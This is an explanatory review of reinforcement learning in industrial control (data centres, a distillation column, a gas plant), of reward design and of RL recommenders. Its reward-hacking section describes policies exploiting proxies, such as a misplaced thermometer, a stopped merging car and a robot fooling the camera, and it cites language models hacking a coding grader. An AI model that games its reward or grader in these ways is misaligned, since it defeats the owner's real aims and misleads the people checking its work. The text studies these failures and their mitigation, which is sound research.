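Meta began its pilot in 2021 in one data-centre region. The policy sets the airflow target for the supply fans, and Meta trained it in a physics-based simulator related to the thermal model described earlier. The program started from recorded conditions, tried different airflow targets in the simulator, and used those with the best rewards as training examples for the policy.

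Meta reports that over a couple of years the pilot cut supply-fan energy by 20% and water use by 4% on average, and that temperatures never went outside their specified range. Fan power rises roughly with the cube of airflow, so cutting airflow by about 7% is enough to save 20% of fan energy. The pilot saves water only when the outside air needs cooling or humidifying.

Meta's charts compare the policy's airflow target with the old control logic's target, so the saving may be calculated rather than measured by metering two periods. If so, it could be too high. The old logic sets its target using the temperature and pressure of the aisles that supply air to the servers. When the policy delivers less air, those aisles may get warmer, and the old logic would then set a higher target than if it had been in control throughout. Alternating the controllers, as at the Trane sites, would avoid this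 problem.

In 2024 Meta said it was extending the method to its existing data centres and planned to use it in new ones designed for AI. This suggests the company is confident in the method, but the published savings still come from only one region.

### The distillation column at ENEOS Materials

The best-documented case of direct control is a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, which separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. The liquid in the column has to stay near a set level, and operators try to heat the column with as much waste heat and as little steam as possible. Rain or a sudden change in air temperature disturbs this balance. Conventional automatic control had not worked for the two main valves, so operators adjusted them by hand.

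Yokogawa, a Japanese automation company, controlled the plant's valves with Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), a reinforcement-learning algorithm it had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Engineers built a simulator from the plant's design data, trained the policy in it and checked the policy against past and live records. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* explains that operators first entered the policy's valve settings by hand. The companies let the policy act alone only after this step, and they kept the plant's interlocks and emergency shutdown equipment in place.

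The first continuous run lasted 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa (2022) reported that the column made only saleable product and that people basically only had to monitor it. But operators phoned their manager several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't considered. An operator has good reason to call when they can't tell whether an unfamiliar action is an improvement or the start of a fault.

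The trial continued after a maintenance shutdown and lasted almost a year in total. In March 2023 the plant's owner, by then called ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the system. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the system kept control stable through outdoor temperature changes of about 40 °C and used 40% less steam than manual control. According to a footnote, the 40% applies only to steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. If this were a tenth of the plant's steam, the overall saving would be 4%. The comparison is also with human operators, so it doesn't show how the policy would perform against a better conventional controller.

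Yokogawa's accounts conflict about which version of the model ran during the year. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa said that the same model stayed in use after engineers modified the plant during the shutdown, and cited this as a sign of robustness. The later customer account describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after that shutdown. If the customer account is right, the second version ran for most of the year, and the record doesn't support the claim that one fixed policy coped with a modified plant. The customer account also reports that the system is still in routine use. It keeps the liquid within 5% of the target level, and the plant's staff want to reach 2%.

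### The Fadhili gas plant

In October 2025 Yokogawa announced a larger use of FKDPP, at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several coordinated policies directly control the unit that removes acid gases, such as hydrogen sulphide, from natural gas. A liquid containing amines absorbs the gases, and steam then heats the liquid to drive them off so that the plant can reuse it. Yokogawa again trained the policies in a simulator, then introduced them in three phases, section by section.

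Yokogawa (2025) reports initial reductions of 10% to 15% in amine and steam use and about 5% in power use, with much less manual intervention. A detailed evaluation was still under way. The paper gives no baseline. It also gives no measurement period, so readers can't tell whether the results include a Saudi summer, when cooling the amine is hardest. Control Global repeated the companies' figures, so its report is not an independent check.

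### Abandoned products and unpublished failures

Microsoft sold Project Bonsai, a platform for training industrial controllers in simulation. It promoted the platform's use by the chemicals division of SCG, whose technology chief said that a good simulation model alone had not been enough. *Microsoft Lays Off Core Metaverse Team* (Mackie, 2023) reported job cuts in the group behind Bonsai, and *Microsoft abruptly axes Metaverse project, triggers staff layoffs* (OnMSFT, 2023) reported in October that Microsoft had discontinued the platform. *Microsoft Shuts Down Industrial Metaverse AI Projects* (Greener, 2023) quoted a company statement that it was proud of the work's impact on customers.

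The closure shows a commercial risk in relying on a supplier's training software. If the supplier drops the software, a plant may be unable to retrain its policy when its equipment changes. The closure isn't evidence that the controllers performed badly, since companies drop products for many reasons.

Failures inside plants are harder to find, because a supplier has much more reason to announce a 15% saving than a trial that its customer switched off. Suppose 20 plants test controllers that save nothing, and each measures its saving with a random error of 5 percentage points. If only plants that measure a saving above 5% publish, about three will do so, and they will report an average saving of nearly 8%. Such luck can't easily explain a 40% cut in steam, but it could account for much of a single-digit saving from a short trial. The ETA trial is valuable partly because its researchers published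 a result in which the learned policy did worse.

The choice of test site can also inflate results. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026) makes this argument about heating and cooling. Shared walls are one plausible cause. If a new controller lets one room get warmer in summer, some of the heat flows into the cooler rooms next door, and their cooling equipment uses extra energy that the trial doesn't count.

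### When a conventional controller does as well

*Deep reinforcement learning in applied control* (Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani, 2026) compares four reinforcement-learning algorithms, including PPO, with a conventional method, linear quadratic integral control (LQI). LQI multiplies each state variable and the accumulated error by fixed constants. An engineer calculates these constants from a model of the system to minimise a weighted sum of squared errors and squared control effort. The researchers used the negative of this sum as the reward, so both kinds of controller had the same goal.

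The tests covered a simulated chemical reactor, two simulated masses joined by a spring, a simulated underwater vehicle and altitude control on a real 27-gram drone. Settling time is how long the system takes to get close to a new target and stay there. Gain margin is how much stronger the system's response can get before control becomes unstable. The ranges cover the four learned controllers.

| System | Settling time, LQI (s) | Settling time, learned (s) | Squared error, LQI | Squared error, learned | Gain margin, LQI (dB) | Gain margin, learned (dB) |
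|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor | 7.7 | 3.3–8.1 | 2.0 | 1.0–1.2 | 40.0 | 1.8–2.5 |
| Masses and spring | 5.7 | 7.7–10.7 | 6.0 | 7.1–8.6 | 21.2 | 1.4–2.9 |
| Underwater vehicle | 6.6 | 2.8–4.5 | 15.2 | 1.7–7.4 | 25.3 | 13.3–16.5 |
| Real drone | 3.6 | 3.0–4.3 | 1.6 | 1.8–2.3 | not given | not given |

Agyei and colleagues conclude that the learned controllers were not significantly better than simple feedback of this kind at standard tasks of holding a target. The gain margins are the most worrying result for a plant. On the masses and spring, LQI would stay stable if the system responded 11 times as strongly as expected, while the learned controllers would become unstable at 1.2 to 1.4 times. This measure is only approximate for a neural network, but a new pump or a cleaned heat exchanger could plausibly change a plant's response by 20%.

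The learned controllers did better in a harder test of the underwater vehicle, which combined rudder limits, a disturbance and behaviour missing from the model. LQI's oscillations grew because of windup, in which the accumulated error keeps building while the rudder is at its limit. All four learned controllers stayed stable, though they overshot the target by 20% to 58%. On a plant raising its pressure from 5 to 10 bar, a 58% overshoot would mean a peak of 12.9 bar.

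This result doesn't show that conventional control fails under such conditions, because the LQI controller lacked the windup protection that engineers routinely add. The researchers also used the same LQI weights for every system instead of tuning them for each, and reported the best of five training runs for each learned algorithm. They acknowledge that model predictive control, which they left out, is arguably a stronger baseline when equipment has limits.

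Few studies have directly compared reinforcement learning with predictive control in real buildings. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) notes that simulation studies have conflicting results, and describes an earlier test in a commercial building where a form of predictive control cut energy use by over 50% and reinforcement learning cut it by 48%. With a difference that small, energy savings give a buyer little reason to prefer either method.

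A well-tuned conventional controller will therefore probably do as well as a learned one when it has to hold a steady target and engineers have a good model of the plant. Learning has more to offer when many settings interact and the best combination changes with the weather, as in a chiller plant, or when earlier attempts at automation have failed, as at Yokkaichi. In both cases, a buyer should ask for a trial against the best conventional controller available, since a comparison with old rules or manual control may show only that the plant had room for improvement.

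### Physical hazards and the time to respond

The kind of damage a wrong action can do depends on the equipment. In a data centre, too little airflow lets hot exhaust air return to the servers, which may shut down or fail. A column distilling butadiene, which is flammable, can flood or run dry. If a gas plant circulates too little amine, toxic hydrogen sulphide stays in the gas it sells. Training on real equipment would make such errors frequent. In Agyei and colleagues' simulated underwater vehicle, control became unstable in an average of 106 to 3,972 episodes per training run, depending on the algorithm.

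Whether a safeguard can prevent the damage depends largely on time. If a reading is a distance $m$ from its limit and approaches it at speed $v$, the safeguard works only if

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{switch}} + t_{\text{recover}} < \frac{m}{v}$$

The three times are how long it takes to notice the problem, hand control to something else, and stop the reading from moving closer to the limit.

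Suppose the factory boiler heats a well-mixed tank of 100 cubic metres at its full 4 megawatts while the factory draws no heat. The water warms by 1 °C every 105 seconds, so a tank 10 °C below its limit takes about 17 minutes to reach it. An operator could notice an alarm and switch the boiler off in that time. The policy decides only once an hour, which is too slow to help, so the temperature check has to run much more often. By contrast, a drone hovering at 1 metre hits the floor 0.45 seconds after its motors stop, too soon for a person to intervene.

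A slow process can also speed up. Many chemical reactions release heat, and a common rule of thumb is that their rate doubles with every 10 °C rise in temperature. A vessel without cooling that starts warming at 1 °C per minute would rise by 30 °C in under 13 minutes, rather than the 30 minutes it would take at a constant rate, and the last 10 °C would take less than two. A safeguard designed for the vessel's normal rate of warming would act too late. Mackie lists avoiding this kind of runaway overheating among the uses of Project Bonsai.

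In the commercial-building test, controller failures often came from errors in the connection between the software and the building rather than from the algorithms. If a cloud-based supervisory policy loses its connection, the conventional controllers hold the last set points, which may be safe for an hour in mild weather but not during a heatwave.

Very slow effects create the opposite problem, because damage builds up without setting off an alarm. At the Trane sites, the order in which the chillers switched on could change only every few weeks, and each chiller had to do its share of the running in that time. Luo and colleagues kept this decision out of the policy's control because its effects lasted much longer than those of the other actions. Mineral deposits and dirt also reduce a chiller's efficiency over months or years, so a policy that speeds up this fouling could pass a three-month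 trial and still cost the owner money later.

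## How a reward is written and how it fails

To write a reward, an engineer turns the owner's aim, such as cheap and safe cooling, into a number that a computer can calculate at every step. The engineer chooses what to measure, weights each measurement and adds penalties for outcomes the owner wants to avoid. The result is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what the owner wants. Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy in a way that fails the owner's purpose. For example, if the reward counts only electricity, a policy can earn an excellent return while slowly fouling the chiller.

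### Putting a price on warm food

Suppose a wholesaler has a cold store that should stay at or below 4 °C. The owner wants low electricity bills and no spoiled food. No instrument measures spoilage directly, so the engineer uses degree-hours, the number of degrees above the limit multiplied by the number of hours. The reward is

$$R = -(\text{electricity cost}) - w \times (\text{degree-hours above 4 °C})$$

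where $w$ is a price in euros per degree-hour.

One evening, when electricity is expensive, the policy could save €30 by letting the store warm to 6 °C for four hours. This would add 2 × 4 = 8 degree-hours. If $w$ is €3, the penalty is €24, so the breach raises the reward by €6 and training will favour it. The breach raises the reward whenever $w$ is below 30 ÷ 8 = €3.75.

A penalty of €4 per degree-hour would prevent this breach, but only while the breach saves €30. If electricity prices spike and the same breach saves €300, the penalty has to be above €37.50. Basing the penalty on the damage is safer. If the breach spoils €2,000 of food, the penalty should be at least 2,000 ÷ 8 = €250 per degree-hour. The owner may want a higher penalty, because €2,000 covers the stock but not the harm to a customer who eats the spoiled food.

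Degree-hours are only a proxy for spoilage. Half a degree above the limit for 16 hours and eight degrees above it for one hour both come to 8 degree-hours, but they may do very different damage. If no saving could justify exceeding the limit, the engineer needs a hard constraint instead of a penalty in the reward.

Using money as the common unit in a reward reduces the number of weights an engineer has to choose. At the ETA Research Factory, the reward included operating costs in money, so only the penalties needed weights. Lademann and colleagues explain that the engineers chose these weights using the existing rule-based controller as a reference.

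In a weighted sum, a gain on one aim can still hide a loss on another. In simulation, the factory's learned policy improved the total reward from −1,839 to −1,345, even though the heat and power units ran for much shorter periods between stops. The average run was still above the manufacturer's minimum, so the owner might accept the shorter runs, but couldn't detect them from the total reward alone.

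### A thermometer in the wrong place

If the cold store's only thermometer hangs beside the cold-air outlet, the policy can run just enough cooling to keep the air there at 4 °C while food at the far wall warms to 6 °C. The system records no degree-hours above the limit, so the penalty is €0 whether the price is €250 or €25,000 per degree-hour.

The thermometer's error depends on the airflow, which the policy controls. Lowering the limit would correct a constant error, such as a reading that is always 2 °C too low, but not this one. The engineer has to move the thermometer or add others among the food.

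A reward can fail in at least four ways, and each needs a different repair:

| Failure | Example in the cold store | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weight | At €3 per degree-hour, spoiling food pays | Change the weight |
| Missing term | Nothing penalises compressor starts, so the policy wears out the compressor | Add a term |
| Corruptible measurement | The policy keeps the thermometer cold while the food warms | Move, add or protect sensors |
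| Right in training, wrong in new conditions | The policy chills butter to −3 °C on cheap night power, which does no harm until a new tenant stores lettuce | Restrict the operating domain, or revise the reward and retrain |

The categories overlap. The lettuce example also has a missing term, a penalty for frost, that wasn't needed while the store held butter. After an incident, an engineer can often narrow down the cause by recalculating the reward from the logs. If the logs contain the degree-hours and the return is still high, the weight is probably wrong. If they show a cold store on the day the food spoiled, the measurement is the first thing to check.

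### What makes a proxy hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. A proxy and a true reward are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

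Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ would then raise the proxy return and lower the true return. If the set contains no such pair of policies, the proxy is unhackable.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, provided the robot makes a fixed choice to clean or skip each room.

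The second proxy also becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Suppose the robot always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten. On average, it cleans 1.9 rooms and scores 0.9 on the proxy. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, its score rises to 1, but it cleans only one room.

Skalse and colleagues consider a set of policies that contains some policy along with every small change to its action probabilities. They prove that a proxy is unhackable on that set only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return.

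The proof uses the fact that expected return is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state. If the weights differ between two rewards, some small change in behaviour will raise one return and lower the other. Suppose the true penalty in the cold store is €250 per degree-hour and the proxy uses €100. A change that saves €150 of electricity and adds one degree-hour raises the proxy return by €50 and lowers the true return by €100.

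The theorem implies that an engineer who leaves minor details out of a reward can't be certain that optimising it will never do harm. Considering only policies that score near the top of the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't avoid the problem, because both sets still allow small changes in probabilities. For a finite list of policies that don't all behave alike, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, but the engineer still has to find it.

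Under this strict definition, misranking a single pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never produce either one. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. The theorem is therefore a reason to test a policy before using it, but it can't be used to predict how often training will go wrong.

A less strict definition from 2024 is closer to what an operator needs to know. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes it as starting with a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the reference policy. For a plant, the natural reference policy is the existing controller.

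A learned policy can do worse than the old controller without reward hacking. On the ETA factory's real network, the learned policy's reward totalled −297 over three days, compared with −95 for the rule-based controller. This comparison is as rough as the others from those short runs, but the learned policy did badly even by its own reward, which suggests a problem with the simulator more than a loophole in the reward.

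### When stronger policies do worse

More effective training can make a flawed reward more harmful, as Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt showed in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They built nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: road traffic, a COVID-19 response, insulin dosing and an Atari game. For each proxy, they trained neural networks of different sizes; the largest had 100 to 10,000 times as many weights as the smallest. They scored each trained network on both the proxy and a separate true reward.

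Training on five of the nine proxies produced policies with low true reward. In four of these cases, the true reward fell abruptly once the network exceeded a certain size, as the policy switched to a different strategy.

In one traffic task, cars joined a motorway from a slip road. The true aim was a short average journey time, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge while slowing the other cars slightly, whereas larger ones stopped the car on the slip road. Stopping one car can raise the average speed if it lets the others drive faster. For example, if 21 cars average 20 m/s when everyone merges, and stopping one lets the other 20 speed up to 25 m/s, the average rises to 23.8 m/s, even though the stopped car never finishes its journey.

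Pan and colleagues also varied other kinds of capability. In the Atari game, larger networks did not lower the true reward, but longer training first raised it and then lowered it. In the traffic simulation, finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward roughly unchanged but reduced the true reward.

Most of the proxies that led to reward hacking were positively correlated with the true reward. An engineer therefore can't show that a proxy is safe just by checking that it has correlated with good results in the past, because training may produce behaviour that isn't in the records.

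Whether a result counts as a failure sometimes depends on whose aim defines the true reward. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's medical risk, which was the proxy, but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues treat this as misalignment because their true reward was the expected cost to a patient with little money. A doctor might reasonably prefer the larger networks' policies.

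The researchers built the flaws into these simulations, so the results don't show how often such failures occur in industry. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a similar threshold among language models. In one coding environment, visible hacking appeared only once a model also showed, when probed, that it could reason about the program scoring its work.

### Driving rewards that favoured a crash

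In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers by other researchers and studied the rewards in ten of them in detail, often by writing to the researchers. For nine of the ten, they could compare the return of a car that stays parked with that of a car that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash the higher return.

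Knox and colleagues also calculated how much risk each reward would accept. They looked for the probability of success $p$ at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return $G$:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) uses an example in which success is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. The formula gives $p$ = 5/6, so driving beats staying parked as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six. If successful trips are 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, that threshold is one crash every 55 km.

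Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, an acceptable policy could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17, whose crash rate Knox and colleagues roughly estimated. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply.

Early in training, a large crash penalty may teach a policy never to move, which is one argument for keeping the penalty small. Knox and colleagues reply that engineers can instead start from a better policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

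All eight research teams that described how they designed their rewards had adjusted them by trial and error until the trained car drove acceptably. Knox and colleagues warn that this can tailor a reward to one algorithm and a short training run. Pan and colleagues' results are a reason to take this warning seriously, since an agent trained for longer or with a larger network may exploit a flaw that the designer never saw.

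Some recent papers still use low crash penalties. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives 100 for reaching the goal and −50 for a collision. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 for success, −10 for hitting another vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If a parked car scores zero and only these terms count, both rewards would favour driving over staying parked even if 60% of trips ended in a crash. This is only a rough check, because both rewards also include terms such as progress or smoothness, which could change the result considerably.

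Better rewards can reduce collisions. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) reports collision rates in dense traffic of 61.9% and 62.7% with two simpler rewards, and 38.8% with one that takes more account of risk. That is still far too high for a real road, although the paper calls such rewards suitable for real-world driving.

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive method for validating driving rewards apart from the eight manual checks that Knox and colleagues had proposed, and considered those hard to apply by hand. Muslimani and colleagues have since turned one check, whether a reward agrees with people about which of two trips is better, into a score. Without ties, it is

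$$\frac{P-Q}{P+Q}$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs on which the reward and the expert agree, and $Q$ the number on which they disagree. If they agree on 12 pairs out of 15, the score is 0.6.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this score helps people write rewards. Eleven practitioners set eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander, six practitioners with the score and five without it. Policies trained on their rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts with the score and 20% without it. The difference was statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain because there were so few participants. Participants with the score still adjusted the weights an average of 44 times, compared with 50 for those without it. The score also covers only the pairs that the expert compared, so it can miss a loophole that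 doesn't appear in any of them.

### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

When the main reward comes only at the end of a long task, engineers often add smaller rewards as hints, a practice called reward shaping. Knox and colleagues found it in 13 of the 19 driving papers, with rewards for behaviour such as staying near the centre of the lane. Careless hints can create loopholes. In a 1998 experiment, a program learning to ride a bicycle received rewards for progress towards a goal and learned to collect them repeatedly by riding in a loop.

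Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid such loopholes. The engineer assigns each state a potential $\Phi(s)$, an estimate of how promising it is, and adds this hint to the reward at each step:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over $T$ steps, the potentials of all the states in between cancel out, and the discounted hints add up to

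$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the plant runs indefinitely and the potential has a finite range, the first term shrinks to zero. That leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on the starting state and not on the policy. The hints therefore change every policy's return by the same amount, so they don't change which policy is best.

Suppose the engineer sets the cold store's potential at €5 for each degree below 4 °C, because a colder store needs less cooling during hours when electricity is expensive. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, cooling from 4 °C to 2 °C in one step earns a hint of 0.99 × 10 − 0 = €9.90. Warming back to 4 °C in the next step costs €10, or €9.90 after discounting, so the two hints cancel. A plain €10 bonus for cooling would reward the policy for repeatedly warming and cooling the store, as long as the electricity cost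 less than the bonus.

Shaping of this kind doesn't fix a flaw in the original reward. If the penalty is only €3 per degree-hour, the best policy will still let the food get warm, even with the hints.

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that in tasks that end, the potential must be zero in every final state. This requirement can mislead the program during learning, as a navigation task in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) shows. In that task, the potential is −1 at the starting distance from the goal and rises towards zero as the program gets closer. Halfway to the goal, a step forward earns a hint of at most 0.12, while stepping into lava earns 0.5 because it ends the task and resets the potential from −0.5 to zero.

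Over a whole run, the discounted hints add up to 1 whether the program reaches the goal or dies in the lava, so only the main reward distinguishes the two outcomes. The hints don't change the best policy, but a program that has rarely reached the goal may take a long time to find that policy. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) also warns that a bad potential can slow learning without limit.

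Some researchers now have language models write rewards, and these rewards don't have to follow this formula. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a bonus repeated at every step can earn an agent more reward if it delays finishing a task. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can't accumulate, though it can still change which behaviour scores best.

### Rewards learned from preferences

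People often find it easier to choose between two examples of behaviour than to set weights. Engineers can show them pairs of recordings and train a neural network to give the preferred recording a higher return. The usual model assumes that the probability of preferring recording A to recording B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{G_A}}{e^{G_A}+e^{G_B}}$$

where $G_A$ and $G_B$ are the returns that the network predicts. If these are 3 and 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 88%. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit people's choices as closely as possible, and the policy then trains on the learned reward.

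This method can capture aims that are hard to put into a formula. Muslimani, Du and colleagues used a variant of it to learn distinct driving styles in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. They also proved that, under idealised conditions, labelling errors do not change the best reward under their variant, as long as people choose wrongly less than half the time on every pair.

That condition fails when a recording misleads everyone. Skalse and colleagues cite a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, and the learned reward wrongly counted this as a grasp. Similarly, if a manager compares records from the cold store's misplaced thermometer, the learned reward will be higher when the outlet is cold, whatever the food's temperature. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable", and recommend validating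 any policy trained on one before using it.

### Limiting how far training pushes a proxy

Skalse and colleagues describe a common pattern in which the proxy and true returns first rise together, then the true return collapses while the proxy return keeps rising. The cold store could easily follow this pattern. Early in training, the policy might save money by moving cooling to hours when electricity is cheaper. Once it has found all the harmless savings, the only way left to raise the reward may be to let food warm where the thermometer doesn't register it.

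An engineer can therefore stop training early or penalise the policy for moving too far from a trusted controller. These limits also prevent some real improvements, and they are hard to set because the proxy return does not show when the true return has started to fall. The abrupt transitions that Pan and colleagues reported make it riskier still to extrapolate from smaller networks.

Another approach is to make training depend less on a single proxy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against a set of plausible proxies that correlate well enough with the true reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) aims to weaken updates where the reward is likely wrong. Both methods could help when an engineer is unsure whether a degree-hour should cost €250 or €500. They are less likely to help if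 every candidate reward uses the same misplaced thermometer and nothing suggests its readings are wrong.

### Independent measures and review by operators

To find out whether a policy serves the real aim, the operator needs measurements that are not used in training. In the cold store, these could include the temperature inside one pallet, the number of compressor starts and a weekly count of spoiled food. The operator should also not use them to choose between trained policies, because that would favour any policy that happens to cool the measured pallet more than the other pallets.

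Reporting each aim separately from the total reward also helps. At the ETA factory, separate reporting showed that the learned policy's main problem on the real network was temperature, which the total alone could not have shown.

If the true result is rarely available, an operator can look for unusual behaviour instead. Pan and colleagues tested detectors that compare a new policy's actions with those of a trusted one. They measured how often a detector rated a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, where guessing would score 50%. Scores ranged from 45% to 89%, and each of the three detectors they tabulated scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks. A new policy can also differ from the trusted one because it is better, so operators need to investigate an alarm before concluding that the policy is bad.

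Before training begins, an engineer can show operators pairs of invented days, such as one with a higher electricity bill and one with warmer food, and check whether the reward ranks each pair as the operators do. A warehouse manager might also ask what happens if a tenant brings lettuce. This review covers only the situations that someone thinks to include.

Once a policy is trained, operators can identify actions that look wrong or wear out equipment. Their objections don't prove that the reward is faulty, since Lademann and colleagues caution that even a policy that performs well may lose operators' acceptance if it runs the plant very differently from the familiar controller. Operators can also wrongly approve a policy if the control-room display shows the reading from the thermometer beside the outlet.

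## Recommendation, advertising and pricing

The environment of a recommender or a pricing policy consists largely of people and competing firms. Customers form habits around what a site shows them, and rivals change their prices in response to a competitor's. The policy therefore changes the system it is learning about, whereas a boiler controller does not change the physics of water.

Unlike the physical dangers of a plant, an unhealthy video feed or an inflated price can't be caught by a temperature limit or emergency stop. The harm is also usually spread over many people, with little to each. An extra cent per litre on 50 million litres of petrol costs drivers €500,000, but few would notice it when filling one tank. The operator may also have no reason to look for the harm, because a policy that earns more by keeping prices high is doing what its owner wanted, rather than reward hacking.

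### YouTube's recommender

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a policy that nominated videos for YouTube's homepage and for the panel beside each video. Many other programs also nominated videos, and a separate model ranked the nominations before users saw them.

The state was a list of numbers that a neural network computed from the user's history and from context such as the device and time. The action was a choice among millions of videos. The reward depended on what the user did next and was zero if the user didn't click the recommendation. The return added up rewards over 4 to 10 hours.

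Google considered realistic simulation of its users unworkable, and purely random exploration would have shown people inappropriate videos, so the policy learned mainly from logs of earlier recommenders. These logs contain mostly the videos those recommenders favoured. Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with ten videos worth 1 to 10 points, where the old recommender shows the worst video ten times as often as the best. A policy trained on the raw logs chooses each video in proportion to its value multiplied by how often it appeared. It picks the best video only 4.5% of the time and averages 5.5 points, whereas always picking the best would average 10.

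To correct this, training multiplies the weight of each record by

$$\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\beta(a|s)}$$

where $\pi$ is the new policy's probability of choosing the video and $\beta$ is the old system's. Dividing by $\beta$ gives more weight to videos that the old system rarely showed. Very large weights make training erratic, so the engineers capped them at about 20. When they raised the cap to about 150, viewing time fell by 0.52%.

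YouTube also shows several videos at once, and a policy that puts nearly all its probability on one video chooses poorly for the rest of the page. The engineers added a second factor, $K(1-\pi)^{K-1}$, where $\pi$ is the probability the policy gives a video and $K$ is set to 16. The factor is 13.8 for a video with a 1% probability and 0.56 for one with a 20% probability. Once a video is likely to appear somewhere on the page, training largely stops promoting it, which leaves room for others.

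In live tests, training on data from a more exploratory policy raised viewing time by 0.07%. Correcting for the old logs nearly tripled the share of nominations from outside the most-nominated videos and raised the number of videos viewed by 0.53%, but did not significantly change viewing time. The factor for multiple videos then raised viewing time by 0.85%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that these effects can't be added because each improvement became the baseline for the next. Chen and colleagues interpret the 0.53% increase as a sign that users enjoyed themselves more, but people may also open more videos because the first ones disappointed them.

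### Recommendation and advertising in 2026

*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends YouTube's approach to several successive choices by multiplying the ratios for each choice. If the new policy is twice as likely as the policy that produced the log to make each of five recorded choices, the record's weight is 32. A few records can therefore dominate training, which makes long-term effects difficult to learn from logs.

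Several large platforms now use generative recommenders, which produce the code for an item piece by piece, much as a language model produces text. Developers usually train them first to predict recorded choices, and some then apply reinforcement learning. One common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), generates several recommendations for the same user, scores them and makes the model more likely to produce those that score above the group's average.

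The Chinese retailer JD.com uses a variant of GRPO on its homepage. *GenRec* (2026) reports that the model raised clicks by 8.5% and transactions by 7.3% without reinforcement learning, and by 9.5% and 8.7% with it. Most of the gain came from the supervised stage. Both versions' gains were statistically significant, but the difference between them may not have been.

Other results also suggest that reinforcement learning adds modest gains to a recommender that already works. In *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026), one GRPO variant changed the time users spent by 0.01% and another by 0.23%. The two variants were tested in different periods, each against its own control. *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation* (2026) tested a related technique, in which a model learns from several teacher models' feedback on its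 own recommendations. On the wholesale site 1688, the technique raised the value of sales by 3.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8% to 6.1%.

Developers may choose a reward partly because it is easy to measure. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes a live-streaming service at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, that uses predicted clicks to steer recommendations without retraining the recommender. The developers chose clicks because they are more frequent and stable than follows or gifts. Watch time rose by 0.7% in a two-week test, so clicks were a useful proxy over that period, but the test was too short to show whether viewers tired of the streams.

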